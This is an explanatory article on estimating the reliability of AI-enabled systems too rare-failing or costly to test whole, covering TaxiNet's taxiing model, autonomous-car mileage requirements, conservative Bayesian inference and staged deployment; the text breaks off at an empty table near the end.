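# Assessing the reliability of AI-enabled systems that cannot be tested end to end

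## Why some systems cannot be tested as a whole

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. Engineers measure the reliability of most products directly, by running many copies in realistic conditions and counting the failures. Many systems with AI components fail too rarely, or cost too much to run, for this method to produce an estimate in a useful amount of time. Engineers have to infer the reliability of these systems from other evidence, and they disagree about which evidence can support the inference.

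An experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways is a small example of the problem. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway. From each picture, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates how many metres the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees its nose points away from that line. TaxiNet is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data. A controller turns the two estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied this system in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* and treated two events as unacceptable: straying more than 8 metres from the centre line, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway, and turning more than 35 degrees, which makes it hard to manoeuvre.

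Either event is a failure, an unwanted event at the level of the whole system. A wrong estimate by TaxiNet is only an error, a wrong output of one component. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, similarly defines a service failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A system can fail rarely even if its components often make errors. With headings sorted into three classes, TaxiNet misclassified 3,333 of 11,108 test images, or 30%, but we can't tell from that figure how often the aircraft ends up on the grass. One wrong heading makes the controller steer slightly the wrong way, and it steers back if the next estimate is right. A run of errors in the same direction is more serious.

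The aircraft, camera, network and controller form a closed loop, a system whose actions change what it senses next. After an error, the aircraft sits at a slightly different angle, so the next photograph shows a view that would not have come up otherwise. A fixed collection of test photographs has no such feedback. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same kind of loop in autonomous cars, which runs from sensing through prediction and planning to steering or braking, and then back to observing the consequences.

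The "stated conditions" in the definition of reliability matter just as much. Engineers describe them with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations that a system meets in real use. Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway once in 10,000 runs by daylight and once in 100 after dark. With the same software, it would fail about 2 times in 10,000 runs at an airport where 1% of runs are in the dark, and about 31 times in 10,000 at an airport where 30% are. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports how TaxiNet's answers differed between bright and dark images for one particular position and heading. On bright images, TaxiNet gave 964 correct answers and named one particular wrong state 44 times. On dark images, it gave 499 correct answers and named that same wrong state 621 times.

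### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Suppose the aircraft has completed n runs without leaving the taxiway, and its developer wants to claim that the probability of failure per run is below some bound p. If the true probability were exactly p, the chance of one clean run would be 1 − p and the chance of n clean runs in succession (1 − p)ⁿ. For a worse aircraft the chance would be smaller still. The developer chooses a small number α, the accepted risk that a bad aircraft passes by luck, and asks for enough runs that

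(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms, and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number of runs:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For p = 0.001 and α = 0.05 the result is 2,994.2, so 2,995 clean runs support the claim at 95% confidence. When p is small, the number of runs needed at this confidence level is about 3/p, so a bound ten times tighter requires about ten times as many runs. A single failure raises the required total to about 4,740. The 95% is a property of the test. An aircraft with a failure rate of one in a thousand or higher would have at most a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. To calculate the probability that this particular aircraft is good enough, the developer also needs some estimate of how likely that was before the test.

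*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to autonomous cars, treating each mile driven as a trial and each death as a failure. US traffic killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. With p = 0.0000000109, the formula shows that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

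Lowering the confidence level to 50%, which carmakers sometimes accept for vehicle components, still leaves a requirement of about 64 million miles. The human benchmark has also changed little. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from the US road safety regulator, estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The lower rate raises the requirement at 95% confidence to about 294 million miles.

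All of these totals are floors, because they suppose that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also worked out two harder cases. To measure a failure rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, an assessor has to observe (1.96/0.2)² failures, or about 96, and at the human death rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. To show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, when it is in truth 20% safer, takes about 11 billion miles if the study is to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a fleet only 5% safer the figure is 215 billion. The miles fall steeply for more frequent events:

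| What the driving should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures seen | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

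Whether a system is "untestable" therefore depends on the event being measured. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had accumulated 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and it reports statistically significant reductions in injury crashes. It publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for one. It collected those miles while carrying passengers, so they came too late to inform the decision to put the cars on the road.

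### Cost, variety and change

Rare events make whole-system testing slow. It is also expensive, since each taxiing trial ties up an aircraft, and it can be dangerous, since the most informative trials are those in which something may go badly wrong. Developers of autonomous cars have kept trained drivers behind the wheel for that reason. This makes the results harder to interpret, because once the driver has taken over, engineers have to work out whether the car would have crashed.

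Then there is the number of different cases. One TaxiNet image has 360 × 200 pixels in three colours, which makes 216,000 numbers. Ten features of a driving situation with ten settings each, such as speed, rain or the distance to a cyclist, already give 10 billion combinations, and at one test per second those would take more than 300 years. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, accordingly regard exhaustive testing of scenarios as infeasible. (A scenario is a stretch of operation under specified conditions, such as crossing an intersection.)

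The formula for n has no term for the number of possible situations, so 2,995 runs drawn at random from the operational profile support the same claim however varied those situations are. Problems arise when the claim must hold in each of a hundred conditions separately, which takes 299,500 runs, or when developers who lack the resources for random trials choose their tests by hand. Zhao and colleagues point out that a hand-picked set can cover every category on a checklist and still leave the probability of failure in use unknown. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. If testing found only faults of this kind, developers could fix many of them and barely change the failure rate.

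Software updates also limit the evidence available for each version. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 span three software versions and an estimated 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, an average of under 40 million miles per version. Even with no deaths, so short a record would support an upper bound of only about 7.7 deaths per 100 million miles, some seven times the human rate. Waymo (2026) put its total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet added roughly 50 million in the following quarter. At that pace, a single release would have to stay unchanged and free of deaths for well over a year to reach Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo pools the miles from its releases and explains that splitting them would weaken the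 statistics. The pooled figure describes the service over time but is less informative about the version now on the road.

Learned components are routinely retrained. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Department of the Air Force, states that deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data, and describes a cycle of monitoring, retraining and redeployment. The Air Force's older practice, in which an aircraft passes development tests and then operational tests before entering service, assumes a finished product.

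All this casts doubt on the formula's assumptions that the system and its operational profile are fixed and that trials are independent, so that the outcome of one run does not change the odds for the next. Salako and Muhammad call independence approximate at best for successive decisions by the same car, and correlated failures can make a long clean record weaker evidence than it looks. In a mailing-list discussion quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini grants that the RAND argument assumes an unchanging system in unchanging use. He still agrees with its conclusion that an assessor whose only evidence is accident-free driving has to wait a long time. Dropping the assumptions does not shorten the wait, since old miles then count for less. There is also a limit to how high a reliability any practicable amount of operation can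 demonstrate.

### A model in place of the system

If engineers cannot run enough trials of the whole system, they can estimate its reliability from a model. The simplest useful kind is a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. For the taxiing aircraft, the states could be centred, drifted, and off the taxiway. At each step, the aircraft moves between them with the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

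| From | To centred | To drifted | To off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Drifted | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Off the taxiway | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An aircraft that starts centred has a 0.01 chance of having drifted after one step. It can leave the taxiway at the second step only if it drifted at the first, which gives a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The chance that it is in the drifted state after two steps is 0.0108, so the third step adds 0.0108 × 0.01 = 0.000108, for a total of 0.000208. Repeating this for 100 steps gives a failure probability of about 0.0107. Under the same model, if poorer estimates in the dark cut the chance of recovering from a drift from 0.90 to 0.60, and the aircraft stays drifted instead, the failure probability rises to about 0.0157.

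Estimating the probability of each step separately takes far fewer observations than estimating the probability of the whole failure. By the rule of 96 observed failures, estimating the two-step failure probability of 0.0001 to within 20% would take about 960,000 trials of the whole system. Each of its two factors is 0.01, and estimating one of them to within 20% takes about 9,600 observations. The margins of error combine, so the product is known less precisely than either factor. Testers can also place the aircraft in the drifted position on purpose instead of waiting for it to get there.

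The chain is an abstraction, a simpler model that keeps only the features needed to answer a given question. It keeps the aircraft's rough position and the odds of moving from one position to another. It leaves out pixels, network weights, weather, the exact distance in metres and the aircraft's history, so an aircraft that drifted a moment ago has the same chance of recovery as one that has been drifting for ten steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues built a more detailed chain for the Boeing system by replacing the camera and the network with a table of probabilities that links the aircraft's true state to the state TaxiNet estimates. The table's size does not depend on how many parameters the network has. Their result assumes that the images used to build the table represent those the aircraft will encounter, and that the distribution of images stays fixed. The result therefore relies partly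 on those assumptions instead of on road or runway testing.

### What can replace the missing tests

Researchers disagree about which evidence can stand in for whole-system trials that nobody can run. Some still rely on operating experience but combine it with prior knowledge about the system, so that a shorter record can support a claim. Others, including Păsăreanu and colleagues, test the learned component by itself and calculate how its errors affect the closed-loop system. Where error rates differ between conditions such as light and dark, some researchers build a separate model for each scenario and combine the results. Those who want guarantees try to prove a bound on the failure probability that holds for the worst case their assumptions allow. Simulation specialists run the whole system in a virtual world, steer the sampling towards rare failures, and correct the estimate for the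 skewed sampling. For language-model agents, which use a language model to choose a series of actions such as searches or file edits, researchers fit Markov chains to records of the agents' steps.

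## The case for relying on operating experience

Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and their colleagues argue that a claim about reliability has to rest on how the system performs in operation. Before operation starts, an assessor can form a limited belief from other evidence, such as proofs, simulations and the history of similar products. The operating record then strengthens or weakens that belief. Many of these researchers work or have worked at City St George's, University of London. They first applied the approach to conventional systems, such as the software that shuts down nuclear reactors.

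There is reason to distrust assessments that end before operation begins. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) recalls that early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems had gone through expensive development and checking.

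Strigini (2025) quantified this kind of doubt in a workshop talk. Suppose an assessor estimates from analysis that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but allows a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true rate is one in 100. The probability of failure on the next mission is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Refining the analysis to 10⁻⁸ would barely change the total, whereas every safe mission makes the higher failure rate a little less likely.

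### Why testing alone supports only modest claims

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. They calculated that testers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure. Such computers are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies.

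It is reasonable to require no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure within 30 years, and the computer is only one of many critical systems on board.

Developers normally repair a program when it fails, so its reliability improves during testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate that improvement, and Butler and Finelli asked whether the extrapolation could shorten the testing time. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. A flight computer that processes ten inputs a second needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend held perfectly, developers would reach that level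 after removing 23 faults, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time for the last fault to cause a failure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in the test records of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost 12-fold, but the average time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and the ones that remain are harder to find and less worth removing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can put an upper limit on the damage it might do.

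These figures depend more on the number of inputs than on calendar time. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years would be enough to test a system that receives one input a day to the flight computer's standard, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Protection systems that act only in emergencies are closer to this case than flight computers are. Bishop and colleagues report that the British nuclear regulator asks for statistical testing as one part of a safety argument. Western aviation regulators instead ask software developers to show good practice and don't require an estimate of the failure probability.

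After the last repair, the assessor has only a stretch of failure-free operation to go on. Take an assessor who starts with no opinion and treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over those possibilities, the chance of n clean trials in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean trials is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m trials will be clean, given that the first n were:

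(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Judged on its operating record alone, a system that has run for a year without failure has roughly an even chance of getting through the next year without one. To be 95% confident about the coming year, an assessor needs about 19 years without failure, and to be 95% confident about the next billion hours, about 19 billion hours. Strigini (2021) concludes that operational testing alone cannot give confidence about a period of future operation longer than the test, and that assessors have to use what they knew before testing began.

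### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier knowledge with new observations. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the system's possible failure probabilities, and updates it using the observations. However, few assessors can justify a complete distribution. An engineer may have grounds for being 90% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but no grounds for saying how the remaining 10% is spread over higher failure rates. Choosing a mathematically convenient curve adds assumptions that the engineer has no grounds for, and these can determine the answer when the trials contain no failures.

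Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, started a line of work called conservative Bayesian inference, which avoids the need to choose a single prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable conclusion.

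Let x be the unknown probability of failure per trial. The assessor has confidence θ that x is at most ε, an engineering goal, and wants to claim that x is at most b, a looser bound. The system then completes n trials without failure. A system with failure probability x does this with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight at each x by that factor. The confidence in the claim is the new weight at or below b divided by the total new weight.

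The share θ lies between 0 and ε, and it supports the claim wherever it falls in that range. Its support is weakest when all of it is at ε, where (1 − x)ⁿ is smallest, and it then contributes θ(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The other share, 1 − θ, lies above ε. Any part of it between ε and b would help the claim, so the worst case puts all of it above b. It does the most damage just above b, since a much worse system would probably have failed during the trials and given itself away. Its contribution is then (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ, and the worst-case confidence is

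θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

To find the number of trials for a required confidence c, set this expression equal to c and solve for n:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − b)].

With ε = 0.0001, b = 0.001 and c = 0.95, an assessor with θ = 0.9 needs about 830 clean trials. The assessor starts at odds of 9 to 1 and has to reach 19 to 1, and each clean trial multiplies the odds by about 1.0009. With θ = 0.5, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the assessor needs about 3,270 trials, which is more than the 2,995 the classical formula requires. The two methods give the same number when θ is about 0.56.

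In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove a more general theorem that allows for failures during the trials. It also sets a lower bound on x to account for accidents that no software could prevent, such as a burst tyre. If no failures occur, the lower bound drops out and the theorem reduces to the expression above.

With this cautious method, no number of clean trials can support a claim tighter than ε, because the assessor has expressed no belief about values below ε. Claims only slightly looser than ε require many trials. For b = 0.00011 and θ = 0.9, the method needs about 74,700 clean trials, compared with 27,200 under the classical formula.

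A prior that is conservative for one claim can be optimistic for another. Suppose the assessor with θ = 0.9 has seen 100 clean trials and wants the average failure probability instead of a bound. With the doubtful share still at 0.001, the average is 0.00018, but if that share were near 0.01, which the stated belief permits, the average would be 0.00049. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore call this conservatism relative. They derive a separate worst case for the claim that the next m uses will all succeed.

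The theorem also assumes that trials are independent. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if an assessor doubts this, a longer failure-free record can eventually lower the worst-case confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026) add that even cautious claims can be too optimistic when records lack details of each failure.

### Two meanings of 95% confidence

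The classical and Bayesian requirements differ because confidence means something different in each method. Classical 95% confidence is a property of the test, while Bayesian confidence is the probability that the system's failure rate is below the bound, given the prior belief and the results.

If 900 of 1,000 systems are good and fail on average once in 10,000 trials, and the other 100 are bad and fail slightly more than once in 1,000, then about 828 good systems and 44 bad ones will have no failures after 830 trials each. A system with no failures then has a 95% probability of being good. The test is still weak, since 44% of the bad systems pass it.

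If only 10 of the 1,000 systems are good, about 7 good systems and 49 bad ones will have clean records even after the 2,995 trials of the classical test, so a system that passed has only a 13% probability of being good. The test did stop 95% of the bad systems, as intended, but people who hear "95% confidence" may easily think it means that a system that passed is 95% likely to be good.

### What the method implies for autonomous cars

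Zhao and colleagues applied their theorem to Kalra and Paddock's question about road deaths. In their example, a company aims to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor wants 95% confidence in the much weaker claim that the cars are at least as safe as humans. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the company has reached its goal needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the classical method. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

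The entire reduction in required driving comes from the prior belief, so the argument works only if someone can justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on separate safety subsystems that stop the car and contain no learned components, because engineers can verify those by established methods. The assessor could then look at how many similar systems, verified just as carefully, proved free of dangerous faults over years of use.

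Bishop and colleagues are less hopeful about cars for ordinary traffic, where a monitor may struggle to recognise a dangerous situation or resolve it. They add that a monitor's effectiveness in one car cannot be estimated without studying that car. Zhao and colleagues themselves leave open how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars.

After a single death, the formula from Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.56 billion miles instead of 69 million, still with 90% prior confidence, while the classical method requires about 435 million. The increase comes from the lower bound on the failure rate, which hardly affects the result when there are no deaths. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. The assessor has said only that the good cars are at least 100 times safer than humans, so in the worst case their failure rate equals that bound. A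 death in such a car would be almost impossible, so one that does occur is strong evidence that the cars are not the good ones. Raising the bound to one death in 10¹² miles cuts the requirement to about 920 million.

### Deploying in stages

A clean record is the strongest evidence about the near future, so a developer can start with a few vehicles and use their record to justify adding a few more. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping. They ask how much further the fleet can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit, rather than whether the failure rate is below some tiny bound. They call that amount of future operation the confidence horizon.

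The simplest version starts from the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. In the worst case, the remaining probability falls on a failure rate low enough that the system could plausibly have run without failure so far, but high enough to make future failures a concern. The table gives Bishop and colleagues' figures for the prior probability that the assessor needs to assign to the system being fault-free.

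| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | For 90% confidence in no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If the next period of operation is as long as the last, an assessor who starts with a prior belief of 82% can reach 95% confidence. If the next period is 100 times as long, the prior belief has to be about 95% already, so the operating record adds almost nothing.

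A clean record justifies a shorter period of future operation when the fleet is growing. With a prior belief of 0.92, two clean months with a fixed number of vehicles justify ten more, a sixfold increase in total operation. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. The same sixfold increase then takes only √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so a clean year justifies about 1.45 more years instead of five.

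Developers can limit the drop in their horizon by expanding more slowly. In one example, a company runs five vehicles at a restricted site for two years and then adds ten a month. Its horizon drops to 10 months when the expansion begins. If it adds three a month during the first year of expansion, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

The scheme suits vehicles in mines or factories, where the task is simple and the design seldom changes. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues recommend it only for early operation. It is hard to believe that a system driving on public roads has no faults, and a single accident reduces the calculated confidence to zero. They consider that drop sensible after a crash in the first 100,000 kilometres. It makes less sense for a large fleet, which will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

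### When the software changes

After a software update, an assessor has to decide how much the old version's record still counts. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90% sure from the start that it had reached the goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. If φ is 100%, the whole record counts for the new version, which needs no further miles to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If φ is 99%, the new version must itself drive about 19 million miles without a death to support that claim, and if φ is 80%, around 170 million.

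The last figure is far higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed starting from nothing, because the assessor had a direct belief that the old version met the goal but knows about the new version only through the comparison. In the worst case, the remaining 20% is the probability that the old version was almost perfect and the update spoiled it. More clean miles on the old version make that slightly more plausible. With φ at 80%, the formula never gives a requirement below about 160 million new miles, however long the old record is.

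*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines a system whose surroundings change while its software stays the same. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in one city, and the share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and holds a separate 80% belief about the failure rate in each season. Some of the winter evidence then carries over, with about 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios counting as much as 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

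Zhao and colleagues reject basing safety decisions on the assumption that cars that have improved with every release will keep improving. A good average trend can include one bad update, and extrapolating from the trend would not reveal it until the next failure. They are equally wary of counting disengagements, when a human driver takes over, because drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger. Drivers may also pay less attention as the software improves, so the count can fall without any gain in safety.

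### The test distance in ISO 21448

The car industry has turned similar reasoning into a test requirement. ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise when a driving system misjudges a situation even though none of its parts is broken. An annex shows how to calculate the distance test cars must cover before testing can stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the calculation for automatic emergency braking, where the hazard is a car that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind.

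The first step is a benchmark from ordinary traffic. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions. A safety factor can make the target stricter. The result is an acceptance criterion, the highest tolerable rate A of unintended braking per kilometre. The standard's example then assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. The rule for failure-free trials then gives the distance τ that the cars must cover without an event for 95% confidence:

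τ = ln(20) / A ≈ 3 / A.

If the criterion allowed one unintended braking event per million kilometres, the cars would have to cover 3 million kilometres without one. A safety factor of two would double the distance. Each hazardous behaviour needs its own calculation. The benchmark is too strict in that most unintended braking causes no collision, but it is also too lenient because emergency braking cannot prevent every collision that human drivers cause.

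For highly automated cars, the same method again requires impractical test distances. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the supplier Continental funded, therefore reviewed the published ways of reducing the driving. For each, they asked whether its effect can be quantified, what threatens its validity, which steps of the argument are missing, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. Several looked promising, but every one had a missing step or another serious shortcoming, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. A draft of a newer standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars that drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much road testing as today's driver assistance systems. That amount is feasible, but a much lower tolerable accident rate would require much more.

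### What Waymo's record can support

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues put Waymo's total at just over 20 million autonomous miles. By June 2026, its driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles, more than ten times as many.

That many miles is more than enough to compare injury rates. At the US rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 209 reported injuries over the same distance. A fleet with a fifth of that rate would have caused about 42, and chance could not plausibly explain a difference that large. The record can therefore support Waymo's claim of fewer injury crashes, as long as the human figures cover similar roads and count crashes in the same way.

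At the human rate, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 5.2% chance of recording no deaths, so even a record with none would just miss the classical 95% standard. With one death, the fleet would need 435 million miles to meet that standard. An assessor also has to decide in advance whether to count people who die in crashes that another driver caused, because the human rate includes everyone killed on the road.

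The operating record also supports predictions only a short way ahead. If the fleet has never had a particular type of accident, an assessor with no prior opinion about it would put the chance of another quarter without one at about 84%, assuming the fleet keeps its recent pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter.

Conservative Bayesian inference supports stronger conclusions from the same miles, but it requires stronger assumptions. Suppose the fleet had caused no deaths, and an assessor had been 90% sure from the start that it was 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor would then need 69 million miles to conclude that the fleet was at least as safe as human drivers, and the fleet has driven almost four times that distance.

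If Waymo then released an update, the answer would depend on φ. An assessor who is 99% sure that the update made nothing worse could accept the new version at once. After ten updates, each with the same 99% assurance, the guaranteed confidence that none of them made things worse falls to 90%, and the formula requires about 88 million further miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it requires about 160 million, or nearly ten months of driving at the current pace with no further changes to the software.

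## The case for testing the learned component and calculating the rest

Corina Păsăreanu, Radu Calinescu and their colleagues propose testing only the part of the system that engineers cannot analyse, and calculating the rest. In the taxiing aircraft, that part is the camera and TaxiNet. The controller follows a short list of rules, and engineers know how an aircraft on the ground responds to steering. Engineers can count TaxiNet's errors on labelled photographs, put the error rates into a model of the loop, and calculate how often the aircraft will fail.

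Testing on stored images takes far less effort than testing the aircraft, but the saving shrinks as the component improves. To show that a particular dangerous error occurs less than once in a million images, testers would need the component to process about three million labelled images without making that error.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) had already described the idea, using the example of a car approaching a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car should stop just before the pavement only if a pedestrian is there. For every position and speed of the car, and every possible classifier output, the algorithm looks up the controller's next move and assigns it the probability of that output. Designers of safety-critical systems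 usually tune a classifier to miss as few pedestrians as possible. Badithela and colleagues found that this is not always best for the whole system, because the car is also required not to stop unnecessarily.

### From labelled photographs to an error table

Boeing supplied 11,108 images, each labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading. TaxiNet's estimates were off by an average of 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. The controller in the study works with coarser information, so Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) divided the 16-metre width of the taxiway into five bands of 3.2 metres each, and headings into straight (within about 11.67 degrees of the centre line's direction), left and right. This sorting means that a small error can count as wrong while a larger one counts as correct. If the aircraft points 11 degrees to the right, an estimate of 12 degrees to the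 right falls in the wrong class, but an estimate of 10 degrees to the left falls in the correct one.

A confusion matrix then records how often TaxiNet reported each true heading as each possible heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

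Dividing each count by its row total turns the table into probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet classifies the heading as straight with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675, as left with probability 0.304 and as right with probability 0.021. It recognises a left heading 96% of the time but a right heading only 52% of the time. The difference may be due to where the camera is. A second table of the same kind covers the five positions. TaxiNet did best on the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from there.

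TaxiNet's errors skew to one side, which its overall error rate of 30% does not show. It misreads a straight heading as left 14 times as often as right, and each left misreading biases the controller toward steering right.

### Closing the loop

The error tables replace the camera and the network. Let α(s, ŝ) be the probability that TaxiNet reports state ŝ when the true state is s, where a state is a position and a heading. The controller chooses the action π(ŝ), and the aircraft moves from s to f(s, π(ŝ)). The probability of going from s to some next state s′ is therefore

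P(s → s′) = the sum of α(s, ŝ) over every ŝ for which f(s, π(ŝ)) = s′.

Several reports can lead to the same steering command, so the probability of that command is the sum of their probabilities. Doing this calculation for every pair of states gives a Markov chain for the whole aircraft. Two extra outcomes represent the two kinds of failure, leaving the taxiway and turning too far.

The chain is small enough to follow by hand for two control steps. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight. Each turn shifts its heading by one class, so two right turns in a row take it from straight to right and then past the 35-degree limit.

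At the first step, TaxiNet reads the heading as left with probability 0.304. The controller usually responds by turning right. But if TaxiNet also places the aircraft to the right of the centre line, the controller goes straight, because a left heading would bring the aircraft back to it. Taking position into account, the probability of a right turn is 0.2658.

The aircraft now points right and is to the right of the centre line, so it should turn left. It turns right again only if TaxiNet both mistakes the rightward heading for a leftward one (probability 211 / 1,972 = 0.107) and places the aircraft on the centre line (probability about 0.344). The model treats these errors as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives 0.0368.

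The probability of a heading failure by the second step is then 0.2658 × 0.0368 = 0.0098, or about 1 in 100. Two left turns in a row add almost nothing to this probability, because TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in the test images.

Nearly all the risk therefore comes from one cell of the table, the 211 images of right headings that TaxiNet read as left. If it had read those images as straight, it would still have misread 3,333 images, an error rate of 30%. But in the model, the controller would have gone straight at the second step, and the probability of a heading failure by then would have dropped to almost zero. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network makes no "blatant" errors of mistaking left for right, which is true of the aircraft's position but not of its heading.

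### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time check, a test that runs alongside the network and rejects images it is likely to misread, so the aircraft does not have to act on every photograph. To build it, they searched for rules describing patterns of activity in TaxiNet's last layers that tend to accompany estimates wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule has eight conditions, each requiring a particular neuron's output to be above or below some value. If an image matches a rule, it fails the check and the camera takes another. After a set number of failures in a row, the system hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot.

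Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 pass the check, or 82.1%. Since the controller now acts only on those, the model needs new error tables built from them alone. The two-step calculation changes as follows:

| Starting centred and straight | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
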